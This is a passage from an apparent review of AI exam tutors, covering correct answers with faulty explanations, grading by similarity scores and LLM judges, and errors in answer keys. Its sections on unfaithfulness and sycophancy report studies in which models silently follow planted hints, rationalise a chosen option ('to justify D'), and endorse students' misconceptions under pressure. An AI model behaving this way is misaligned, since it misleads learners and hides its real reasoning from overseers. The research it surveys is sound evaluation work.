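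The choice of model still makes a large difference under any of these definitions. At the rates measured in the two Spanish studies, Qwen3-8B would answer about 112 of 200 items correctly when asked to explain its answers, but about 43 of those correct answers would come with a wrong reason. GPT-5.2 would answer about 190 correctly, and between two and 14 of those would have faulty explanations. If every wrong answer also came with a faulty explanation, checking against the answer key would expose between 40% and 85% of GPT-5.2's faulty explanations and about two-thirds of Qwen3-8B's. However, a student using Qwen3-8B would see 131 faulty explanations in total.

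## Why can a model give a right answer and a wrong explanation?

### Choosing takes less knowledge than explaining

Take an item in the style of the CFA exam. A three-year bond with a face value of 100 pays a 5% coupon once a year, and investors require a yield of 6%. The options for its price are A) 97.33, B) 100.00 and C) 102.72. One fact is enough to answer it: a bond is worth less than its face value when its yield is higher than its coupon. Only A is below 100. An explanation that teaches the candidate to price bonds must discount every payment correctly:

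5/1.06 + 5/1.06² + 105/1.06³ = 97.33

A model that left out the second coupon would get 92.88, still choose A as the closest option, and teach a faulty method.

The model can also answer correctly while giving wrong options substantial probability. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) gives the probabilities that GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, assigned to the four options of one test question. The correct option received 63.7% and two wrong ones received 20.7% and 14.2%. The answer counts as correct because the right option only has to rank first, whereas an explanation is correct only if every statement in it is true.

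Stronger models know more facts, which should help them explain their answers correctly. In the Spanish residency study, the smallest model gave wrong reasons more often than the two largest. Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model, still gave wrong explanations with some of its correct answers about software terms.

### Errors that never reach the answer

A model can also make a mistake in its reasoning that it never uses to reach its answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped the text that models write before answering. They split each text into steps, linked every step to the earlier ones it drew on, and had a language model judge whether the steps were correct. They could then follow each wrong step forward to see whether the final answer depended on it.

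When three open reasoning models worked on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, 79.6% of their wrong steps were not used to reach a final answer. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% were used to reach a correct one. This last group contains the clearest cases of a right answer based on a wrong reason. The unused errors do no harm if the student never sees them, but they can mislead the student if the tutor repeats them in its explanation.

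Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to catch its mistakes. In one chemistry item, a model first put the mass of an ethoxy group (OCH₂CH₃) at 31, then recalculated it correctly as 16 + 29 = 45. When models explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. They checked their work midway about 19 times per text and checked a finished answer about six times. These results fit the earlier finding that GPT-5.2 gave fewer wrong explanations with reasoning switched on. However, the study did not test leading commercial models or use certification exams.

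### Training that rewards only the answer

Developers train reasoning models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a question, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. With an *outcome reward*, only the final answer counts:

reward = 1 if the final answer matches the key, −1 if it does not

DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a reward of this kind. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) explains that the method is reliable and takes few resources because a program has to check only the final answer. The alternative is a *process reward*, which scores the intermediate steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says process rewards are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier for a model to exploit.

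In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model answered a question about two pictured pairs of magnets. It correctly chose option B, but first stated that the first pair attract each other. The picture shows two south poles facing each other, so they repel. An outcome reward would score this attempt as highly as one with sound reasoning. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports the same weakness in training a model on medical multiple-choice questions. In theory, a model could learn to guess or recall the answer and then write a plausible justification for it, a strategy that *The Policy Cliff* (2025) calls optimal under an outcome reward.

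Outcome rewards indirectly give models some incentive to reason soundly, because sound steps lead to the right answer more often than unsound ones. This incentive is weaker when guessing is likely to succeed. Blind guesses are often right on three-option items, but almost never on problems with an open numerical answer.

Even on open mathematics problems, the indirect pressure may not be enough. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check correct solutions by three other models and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions that had flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

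To address this, Ding and colleagues cut the reward for a correct answer with flawed reasoning from 1 to 0. The training compares each attempt with the average score for the same question. While wrong attempts outnumber sound ones, the average is below 0, so the training still encourages flawed but correct attempts. Once sound attempts outnumber wrong ones, the average rises above 0 and the training discourages flawed attempts. The change reduced the share of flawed solutions and improved accuracy. More training on answers alone therefore may not improve the explanations, but scoring the steps can, at least in the small and medium-sized models they trained.

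### Explanations that do not report the cause

A model's explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that something other than the stated reasoning led the model to its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested for this by planting a bias in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), the bias changed the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention it.

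In later, similar tests, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that option, they check whether the model acknowledges using the hint in its written reasoning. In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

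Anthropic illustrates the problem with a medical question about which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases cancer risk. When given a hint that the answer is fish, the model argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint. The experiment deliberately rewarded models for following wrong hints, so the example shows that a model can learn to do this but doesn't indicate how often an ordinary tutor does.

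Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open models with 498 questions. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit and the grading was more generous. The results also depend heavily on the grading method. Across all the models, one method gave 69.7% and another gave 82.6% for the same responses. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how faithful a model is in general, though both studies found many hints that the reasoning did not acknowledge.

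Young also compared the models' written reasoning with the answers users read. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A student who reads only the tutor's reply may therefore miss an influence that appears in the model's reasoning.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions. When given a simple hint, every model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that option with no hint. The increase was 3 percentage points for two models and 38 points for GPT-5.5. On one biology item, Opus 4.8 reasoned to option A and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." When the models had to calculate which option the hint pointed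 to, undisclosed use almost disappeared, with an increase of at most 5 points. Either the models needed to write out the calculation, which revealed that they were using the hint, or they were less inclined to follow such hints at all.

Newer or larger models aren't reliably more faithful. GPT-5.5 had the largest increase in Dhoot's test, and Young found almost no relationship between faithfulness and model size. Anthropic found that more training with an outcome reward raised faithfulness at first, but it then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

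The evidence for longer reasoning is better. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that models mention hints much more often when they are allowed to reason for longer. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer reasoning generally makes it easier to tell what a model did. However, the length of a particular explanation is not a sign that it is faithful. In Anthropic's test, unfaithful explanations were longer on average than faithful ones.

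Zaman and Srivastava also object to the hint test itself. A model performs many calculations in parallel, and any explanation in words must leave most of them out, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In some of their models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The objection weakens the claim that most explanations are unfaithful, but it doesn't apply well to cases like the biology item, where the model changed its argument to reach the hinted option.

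An unfaithful explanation, which misdescribes how the model reached its answer, can still be correct about the subject and teach it well. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

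A faithful explanation can also be false. If MedGemma rejected that option because of its error about fibrosis and clubbed fingers, its explanation gave the actual reason, but a student who believed it would still learn something untrue. For exam preparation, the truth of an explanation matters more than its faithfulness. Faithfulness still matters when a student uses the explanation to judge whether the answer is right, because a model that writes arguments to fit a chosen option can also write a convincing one for a wrong option.

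### Why asking for reasons can change the answer

A language model generates its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model gives the answer letter first, it chooses without written steps and then produces an explanation to match. If it gives its reasons first, the choice of letter depends on them too. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* compares written reasoning to a scratchpad, which is more a tool for working things out than a report of how the model did so.

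A scratchpad can help or hurt accuracy. In the bond item, writing out the three discounted payments should lead the model to A. But if it begins by writing that a yield above the coupon makes a bond trade above its face value, it will probably choose C, even if it would have picked A when asked only for a letter. This may partly explain why Gemma-3-27B's score on the Spanish residency questions fell from 77% to 62% when it had to justify every option.

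How much the written steps matter depends on the task and the model. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning to see whether their answers changed. The models relied heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. In Dhoot's test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could do multi-digit multiplication without writing anything down, while most of the other models needed written steps. Stronger models may therefore lose less accuracy when they answer directly. More of their explanations could also be added to answers they would have given anyway, which would make a right answer weaker evidence that the explanation is sound.

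### Why confidence is a poor warning

A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to the chosen option. It measures how far that option is ahead of the others, not whether the statements in the explanation are true. In the bond item, a model could give A a probability close to 1 because the other two prices are impossible, yet be unable to discount the payments. In the Spanish residency study, confidence likewise did not distinguish correct answers with wrong reasons from those with sound ones.

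The wording of a student's prompt can also make a model nearly certain of a wrong answer. On the question described above, GPT-4.1-nano's probability for option C, which was wrong, rose from 20.7% to 98.9% when Arvin's prompt suggested it. When the prompt mentioned A and D, which were also wrong, the probability of D rose from 14.2% to 99.9%. These results come from one question and one small model.

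A familiar name can also make a model overconfident. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about unfamiliar things, and that a familiar name can switch this default off. Sometimes the model has learned nothing about the subject except its name, and it then invents an answer. A question about a clause in a well-known industrial standard could plausibly have the same effect, because the standard's name is much more common than the text of the clause.

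Doubts that a model expresses while reasoning are more informative. Lee and colleagues found that 78.1% of steps were correct when the model's comments on them were favourable, 66.2% when the comments were uncertain and 45.6% when they were critical. More than a fifth of the steps with favourable comments were therefore wrong. Longer reasoning leaves more room for such comments, but they help a student only if the tutor passes them on.

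### Agreeing with a student's mistake

Students often include their own view in a question, and models tend to agree with it, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Arvin gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, with and without a student's suggested answer. Mentioning a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and mentioning the right one raised it by about as much, so such a tutor is most accurate for students who already know the answer.

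Larger models were generally harder to sway, but GPT-4.1 was swayed more easily than the older GPT-4o. The models could reply only with a letter, so the experiment didn't test whether reasoning before answering would have helped.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested full tutoring replies from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each dialogue, a simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pressed for agreement. The researchers judged whether the tutor's next reply endorsed the misconception or made the correction unclear. Each model failed in about 14% of dialogues, but under different kinds of pressure.

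| How the student pressed for agreement | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited notes, a textbook or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor not to say they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Defended the mistake with advanced terms that did not apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |

A candidate working on the bond item might write that their lecturer's notes say the price is above 100 when the yield exceeds the coupon. A good tutor would say that the notes have this backwards or that the candidate has misread them. A sycophantic tutor might find a special case in which the notes could be right and leave the candidate believing that C is defensible. Economics was a weak subject for GPT-5.2, which deferred to the student in 28.6% of economics dialogues when the student asked not to be corrected.

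The overall rate of sycophancy may be an underestimate. Two language models judged the replies, and the researchers settled every disagreement themselves. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 of them sycophantic. If that sample is representative, the true rate is about 23%. As a judge, GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies.

Kasneci and Kasneci conclude that strong reasoning and resistance to pressure are separate abilities, since GPT-5.2 handled misplaced jargon well but gave way to personal appeals. They did not vary how long the models reasoned, so their study can't show whether more reasoning would help. A tutor that never changed its answers would miss valid corrections. In *SycEval*, a test of older models, users' objections moved the model to a correct answer in 43.52% of cases and to a wrong one in 14.66%. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha therefore proposes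 measuring whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones.

### Errors that build over several turns

The model produces each reply from text that includes its earlier replies. If the tutor wrongly agrees that the bond trades above its face value, the candidate may next ask what happens when yields rise further. The tutor might answer that the price rises, which is consistent with its first mistake but wrong, because the price falls. If the candidate then asks how to protect a portfolio against rising yields, the tutor could give the opposite of the right advice, even though each reply follows from the last.

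In *The Yes-Bot Problem*, Mishra calls this "conversational drift" and argues, from teaching experience rather than measurement, that beginners are the least able to notice it. Young's study offers some indirect evidence. One of its hints was a false claim that the model had already answered the same question with a particular wrong option. This hint changed answers less often than most of the others, but when it did, the model acknowledged it in its reasoning in only 35.5% of cases, the lowest rate for any of the written hints.

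Research on longer tutoring conversations is scarce. Kasneci and Kasneci scored only the reply that followed a single round of pressure. *Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), a Princeton thesis, introduces a test based on simulated conversations about school mathematics and notes how little work exists on sycophancy in education. It is therefore unclear whether stronger models or longer reasoning stop errors from building up. A student can paste the question into a new conversation without suggesting an answer. This removes the earlier mistake and the student's hint, though the model may still make the same mistake.

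## Does agreement with a reference explanation show that an explanation is right?

Few researchers can pay experts to read thousands of explanations, so many instead compare a model's text with a *reference explanation*, which an expert has written or approved. A program can score how similar the two are, or a second language model, called an *LLM judge*, can grade the model's text. Either way, the result depends on how well the method detects errors and on whether the reference is right.

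### Texts as vectors

*Semantic similarity* is a number for how close two texts are in meaning. To compute it, a program turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and usually takes the *cosine similarity* of the two vectors:

cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

The dot product **a** · **b** multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The length ‖**a**‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in **a**. Dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths stops a text from scoring higher just because it is longer.

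The simplest vectors count how often each word occurs. Here are the counts for a reference sentence about bonds, a false statement and a true one.

| Word | Reference: "higher yields mean lower bond prices" | False: "higher yields mean higher bond prices" | True: "when yields rise, bonds fall in value" |
|---|---|---|---|
| higher | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| yields | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mean | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lower | 1 | 0 | 0 |
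| bond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| prices | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| when, rise, bonds, fall, in, value | 0 each | 0 each | 1 each |
| Length of vector | √6 | √8 | √7 |

The dot product of the reference and the false statement is 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6, so their similarity is 6 / (√6 × √8) = 0.87. The true statement scores only 1 / (√6 × √7) = 0.15 because the one word it shares with the reference is "yields" ("bond" and "bonds" count as different words).

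A common refinement, TF–IDF, gives less weight to words that appear in many texts, but it still compares vocabulary. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) used it to compare the wording of 15 models' explanations of statistics questions. They found that explanations by models from the same company were worded slightly more alike, which is the kind of similarity TF–IDF can measure.

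*Sentence embeddings* are a bigger improvement. A neural network converts the whole text into a vector of fixed length, and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. A good embedding can therefore give similar vectors to "bonds fall in value" and "lower bond prices", which mean much the same. But as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains, which texts count as similar depends entirely on the network's training. Many networks learn mainly to match texts on the same topic, so they may place a statement close to its opposite.

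### Negation and reversed direction

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, used MPNet, a popular embedding model, to measure how similar several sentences were to "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which scored 0.78. They attribute this to how these models learn the meaning of words from the surrounding text. Opposites such as "rise" and "fall" appear in much the same contexts.

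Newer embeddings have the same weakness. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. In about 23% of cases in a larger test, the models ranked a sentence's negation above a sentence that people considered nearly equivalent. That rose to 52% for sentences that people considered only roughly equivalent.

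Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested instructions in which a small edit had changed the meaning. One told staff to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness. Replacing "withhold" with "administer" gave a similarity to the original of 0.96. A production system that was supposed to flag such changes approved all 56 that Frias tried. It was particularly bad at detecting changed quantities and "must" weakened to "should", details that questions on standards and regulations often depend on. Frias also tested a ready-made tool that accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. Depending on the embedding model, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers.

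Embeddings carry some information about direction. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best models ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. In ordinary writing, though, a reversal usually changes a word or two while a paraphrase changes most of the words, so word overlap favours the reversal. The tests were small, and one person labelled all the pairs.

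Extra training on negated sentences also helps. After Truong and colleagues retrained MPNet this way, the "hoax" sentence's score fell to 0.39 and the "no doubt" sentence's score rose to 0.85. On a search test built around negation, correct rankings rose from 8% to 41%, where chance is 25%. The retrained model scored lower on ordinary search tasks, so developers have a reason not to make this training the default.

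Similarity can still separate right answers from wrong ones on average. In *From Small to Large*, medical answers that an LLM judge marked correct had an average similarity of 0.695 to the reference, against 0.284 for those it marked incorrect. This is an easy case because a wrong diagnosis usually has a different name from the right one. When the task was to reconstruct exam questions from memory, the averages were much closer, at 0.571 and 0.431.

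On long professional answers, embedding similarity may track human grades no better than word overlap does. *BenGER* (2026) compared automatic scores with human grades for 45 answers to German law problems. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.32 with the grades, while three measures of word overlap reached about 0.70. Some correlation was to be expected, because the graders used the same reference solutions as the automatic measures.

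### GPT-5 on rehabilitation board questions

Muasher-Kerwin, Hughes and Sanatizadeh (2026), in *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, applied embedding similarity to exam explanations. In November 2025 they entered 300 multiple-choice questions into ChatGPT with its default settings, as a student might. The questions came from preparation materials for three licensing exams, 100 for each exam. GPT-5 correctly answered 91% of the questions in physical therapy, 79% in occupational therapy and 83% in speech-language pathology.

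The researchers then compared its explanations with the publishers' rationales, using the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and found a mean similarity of 0.707. They also sorted the questions by the type of reasoning required. The accuracy figures below combine the three fields.

| Reasoning required | Questions | Correct answers | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive: apply a general rule to a case | 70 | 91% | 0.730 |
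| Analytical: examine parts and how they relate | 81 | 88% | 0.714 |
| Inferential: draw a conclusion from evidence | 70 | 77% | 0.685 |
| Inductive: generalise from examples | 47 | 83% | 0.675 |
| Evaluative: judge something against criteria | 32 | 78% | 0.671 |

The differences in similarity are statistically significant but small, with a range of only 0.06. They may have little to do with the quality of the reasoning. A rule has a standard wording, so two people who explain it correctly will tend to use the same terms, whereas two sound judgments about a patient can be worded quite differently.

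Muasher-Kerwin and colleagues warn that similarity "reflects linguistic alignment rather than equivalence in clinical reasoning". They still call the similarity high, which is hard to judge without a baseline. In Cao's tests, most embedding models gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to sentences that people considered almost unrelated, and one family of models gave them 0.6 or more. Cao did not test the model used here. A simple baseline would be the similarity between GPT-5's explanations and the rationales for *other* questions in the same field. If that were 0.6, a score of 0.707 would show little more than that the explanation was on topic.

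The average also combines explanations for right and wrong answers, and the researchers reviewed only the incorrect responses for recurring problems. We therefore can't tell from the study how many of the 253 correct answers came with a faulty explanation.

Low similarity doesn't show that an explanation is wrong either, because there is often more than one good reason to reject an option. In the Spanish residency study, the judge rated 64% to 74% of the models' reasons for rejecting wrong options as valid but different from the physician's, and 14% to 18% as the same. Scoring explanations by their similarity to the physician's text would give many of those valid reasons low scores.

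### Are LLM judges better than similarity scores?

Unlike cosine similarity, a language model judge can take an explanation's reasoning into account, and judges seem to have a large advantage in one recent comparison. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Using LLMs for Automated Assessment of Student Self–Explanations* (Lekshmi-Narayanan, Hassany and Brusilovsky, 2026) tested both methods on students' explanations of individual lines of code, which human annotators had labelled correct or incorrect. The best judge, based on the old model GPT-3.5, reached an accuracy of 0.96, compared with 0.65 for the best similarity method.

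These figures are not comparable, because the judges and the similarity methods were tested on different sets of explanations. The paper describes the test data as balanced between correct and incorrect explanations, but its detailed counts show that this was true only for the similarity methods. Their set was balanced by adding incorrect explanations generated by another language model. The judges graded the original student explanations, of which 1,794 were correct and 60 incorrect, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 0.97.

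| Method | Accuracy | Wrong explanations caught | Correct explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best similarity method | 0.65 | 700 of 1,794 (39%) | 184 of 1,794 (10%) |
| Judge told that a correct explanation describes what the line does | 0.96 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 20 of 1,794 (1%) |
| Judge given no definition of "correct" | 0.96 | 1 of 60 (2%) | 22 of 1,794 (1%) |
| Judge told that a correct explanation says why the line is there | 0.80 | 31 of 60 (52%) | 337 of 1,794 (19%) |

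The judge with the lowest accuracy caught the most errors, and one of the two with the highest accuracy caught almost none. These results show why accuracy is a poor measure of a grader when most of the tutor's explanations are sound. If 95% of them are sound, a grader that approves every explanation is 95% accurate but catches no errors. The results don't show that judges beat similarity scores, although a current model would probably do better than GPT-3.5.

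*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested this more directly by adding more and more factual errors to answers and checking whether the scores fell. Scores from LLM judges tracked the errors less reliably than scores from methods that split an answer into separate statements and check each one against the reference. Splitting seems well suited to exam explanations, where one false sentence about a distractor can be easy to miss among several true ones.

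### Checking a judge against an expert

Before relying on a judge, researchers can compare its grades with an expert's. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, for a judge of answers to 170 real questions from a Python course. The judge scored each model's answer from 0 to 5 for how well it covered the main teaching points in an expert's reference answer to the same question.

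The team tested the judge on 100 other model-generated answers that an expert had scored on the same scale. Half were padded with filler, and half were concise but incomplete. The team compared the judge's scores with the expert's, revised the judge's prompt to reduce the differences, and repeated the process.

The judge gave exactly the expert's score in 55% of cases and came within one point in 91.66%. Cohen's weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.655. This agreement is probably good enough to compare the average quality of two tutors, because small errors in both directions partly cancel out. It is less adequate for deciding whether a particular explanation is fit to show to a student, since a single point could change the decision.

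There are two reasons to expect the judge to do worse on a certification tutor's explanations. First, the team tuned the prompt on the same 100 answers it used to measure agreement, so agreement on new answers may be lower. Second, the judge scores whether an answer covers the expected points, and the test answers were chosen for being wordy or incomplete. They don't show how the judge would score an answer that makes every expected point and adds a false one.

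*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used LLM judges. The studies that compared these judges with experts often found moderate to strong agreement, but the level of agreement varied substantially between tasks. A judge that has passed a test on one task therefore needs testing again before it is used for another.

The review also lists common biases in judges, which may favour the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or text from a related model. Researchers can reduce some of these biases by shuffling the order, hiding which model wrote the text and limiting its length. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The automatic examiner overvalued length and correct legal style, and sometimes rated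 answers with fatal flaws as close to passing. The judge in *BenGER*, by contrast, gave less credit than human graders to answers whose wording resembled the reference.

### Why reasons are harder to judge than answers

Judges are very good at recognising a correct final answer but much less reliable about the reasoning. In Beesetty's *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers of 11 languages and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, assessed the same 179 solutions to mathematics problems. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the final answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but their agreement was barely above chance on whether a failed solution had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it (kappa 0.093).

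A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.659, which suggests that the category was not simply too vague. When Beesetty gave the judge the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.636. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the judge's original prompt. Researchers can fix this problem, but they need human labels to detect it.

Sorting each error into a single category is also a problem because the most common type of error can depend on the order of the categories. Half of the failures fitted more than one of Beesetty's categories, and the program assigned each failure to the first category that matched. Reversing the order of two categories changed the most common type of failure for 11 of the 12 models. Other studies that give each error one label, such as Yao and colleagues' study of CFA errors, could have the same problem.

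For a tutor, the most important case is a correct answer with a flawed explanation. To find the flaw, a judge has to know the subject and check each step. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) describes this as typically more demanding than judging the final answer.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this case by having models grade their own explanations. They asked each of ten models to give a correct answer with a deliberately flawed explanation, and later asked the same model whether the explanation was flawed. The average score was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.90, but GPT-5 scored −0.05. When the explanations were deliberately incomplete instead of wrong, the average fell to −0.08.

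A model may score low on this test because it missed the flaw or because it failed to write a flawed explanation in the first place. Either way, asking a tutor to check its own explanation is a doubtful safeguard, and for some models it may be no better than chance.

Judges also tend to fill gaps in an explanation instead of flagging them. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution that drew a conclusion from two facts but left out the rule connecting them. A formal proof checker rejected the step, while the LLM judges accepted it. Ejaz and colleagues found a similar problem in their test of software definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. One definition lacked a condition about when a computer loads pages into memory. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the condition in its own reasoning and then approved the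 incomplete definition.

Filling in steps that an explanation omits is a serious weakness in a judge of teaching material. Suppose a tutor explains the price of the 5% bond by writing only that "investors require 6%, so the price is below 100". A judge that knows the subject will add that the yield is higher than the coupon. A beginner may not make that comparison, which is what the item tests.

Judges do better when a step contains something they can calculate. In *C2-Faith* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini tended to catch altered steps that contained concrete mathematics. It more often accepted those written in general procedural language, describing them in terms such as "a valid next step". If this carries over to certification exams, judges will be more dependable on bond pricing than on professional ethics or the choice of treatment.

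### Errors in answer keys and references

Agreement with a reference doesn't show that an explanation is right if the reference itself is wrong. McGee and colleagues checked the answer keys before scoring their 15 models on three statistics exams. They reviewed by hand every multiple-choice question on which at most one model's answer matched the key. On a high school exam from Arkansas, 2 of the 25 answers in the key were wrong. One of them listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. They found no errors in the keys for the other two exams, which had 48 multiple-choice questions in total.

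This check takes little effort, but it finds only errors in the answer key that the models don't share. If an outdated rule appears in both the key and the models' training data, the models' answers will match the key and nobody will review the question. A shared error can also make all the models' answers differ from a correct key, so a person still has to decide which answer is right.

Expert explanations can also be wrong. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that the physician's answer differed from the official key on 15 of 123 Spanish residency questions (12%), but they did not establish which was right. The key may have been wrong on some questions and the physician on others, and some may have had two defensible answers. They sensibly excluded these questions, but students probably most need a careful explanation when the answer is disputed.

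Researchers can introduce further errors when they assemble the data. Two published sources of the Spanish answer keys disagreed on 43 of 773 questions, 30 of them from the 2017 exam. When all four models gave the same answer, it matched the 2017 key 36% of the time, compared with 85% to 93% in other years. This suggests a problem with the data rather than an unusually hard exam, and the team left 2017 out of its main accuracy results.

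A faulty item can also make sound reasoning look like a failure. Beesetty found a word problem about spotted puppies in which the Bengali and Chinese translations had lost the phrase saying that one group of 702 puppies had spots. The English version gives 801 spotted puppies out of 900, or 89%, but the translations support only 99, or 11%. All 12 models scored zero on the two affected items in both languages. The judge, which had the English-based reference answer, often attributed the errors to the models dropping a detail. A human reviewer noticed that the detail was missing from the question.

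### What a sound evaluation would report

An evaluation of a tutor should report answer accuracy separately from the share of correct answers that have faulty explanations. It should also define what counts as a fault and give separate counts for false statements, missing steps and wrong reasons for rejecting incorrect options.

At least two experts should independently check a random sample of the explanations given for correct answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and the study should report how often the experts agree. The sample has to be large if faults are rare. Even if the experts find no faults in 300 explanations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%.

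An LLM judge can then extend the work to thousands of explanations. The researchers should test it on expert-graded explanations that they did not use to write its prompt, including enough faulty ones behind correct answers. They should report the share of faulty explanations it catches and the share of sound ones it wrongly flags. With these two rates, they can correct the judge's raw count:

estimated fault rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

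Suppose a judge flags 21% of a tutor's explanations as faulty. If it catches 60% of faulty explanations and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones, the estimated fault rate is (0.21 − 0.15) / (0.60 − 0.15), or about 13%. If it instead wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, the estimate falls to 2.5%. Researchers can't estimate the fault rate precisely with such a judge unless they know very well how often it wrongly flags sound explanations.

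Similarity scores need a baseline from mismatched questions and a test with reversed statements, such as the false sentence about bond prices. Even with these checks, the scores are best used to help choose which explanations an expert should read.

A study should report who wrote its reference explanations, how it checked the answer keys, how many items it excluded, and its results with and without the disputed items. It should also publish the individual grades. Beesetty found the missing puppy detail only by splitting the disagreements between the judge and humans by language and reading the items behind the largest gaps.

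## How many errors remain when the tutor is given the correct answer?

A practice bank already contains the answer to every item, so a study app can put the correct answer in the prompt and ask the model only to explain it. This prevents wrong choices, but the tutor still has to explain the items it finds hard. In the earlier example of 200 items, the tutor answered 20 wrongly and gave faulty explanations for 15% of the other 180, or 27, so 47 items had errors. If the tutor is given the answers and explains the 20 hard items as well as the rest, 30 of its 200 explanations will be faulty. If its explanations are faulty for half of the hard items, the total will be 37.

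How many errors remain also depends on what the app gives the model. The letter of the correct answer identifies the right option but doesn't explain why it is right. A worked solution includes the reasoning, while textbook passages supply facts that the model must use to work out the reasoning itself.

### Supplying only the answer

In *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025), evaluators posed as students and asked five OpenAI models, in versions from 2024, for help with 30 college algebra problems. The models, which were not given the answers, reached the right one in 88.6% of the 150 dialogues, but reviewers judged only 56.6% of the dialogues entirely correct. At least 32% therefore reached the right answer but contained a mistake along the way. Supplying the answers could have corrected at most the other 11.4%, unless knowing the answer also improved the steps.

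In a pilot study reported in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four small, recent models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the same problems with and without the correct answer. In the first test, the models had to find faulty steps in worked solutions, with three broad types of fault. Having the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons (four models, three types of fault) and a negligible difference in the other.

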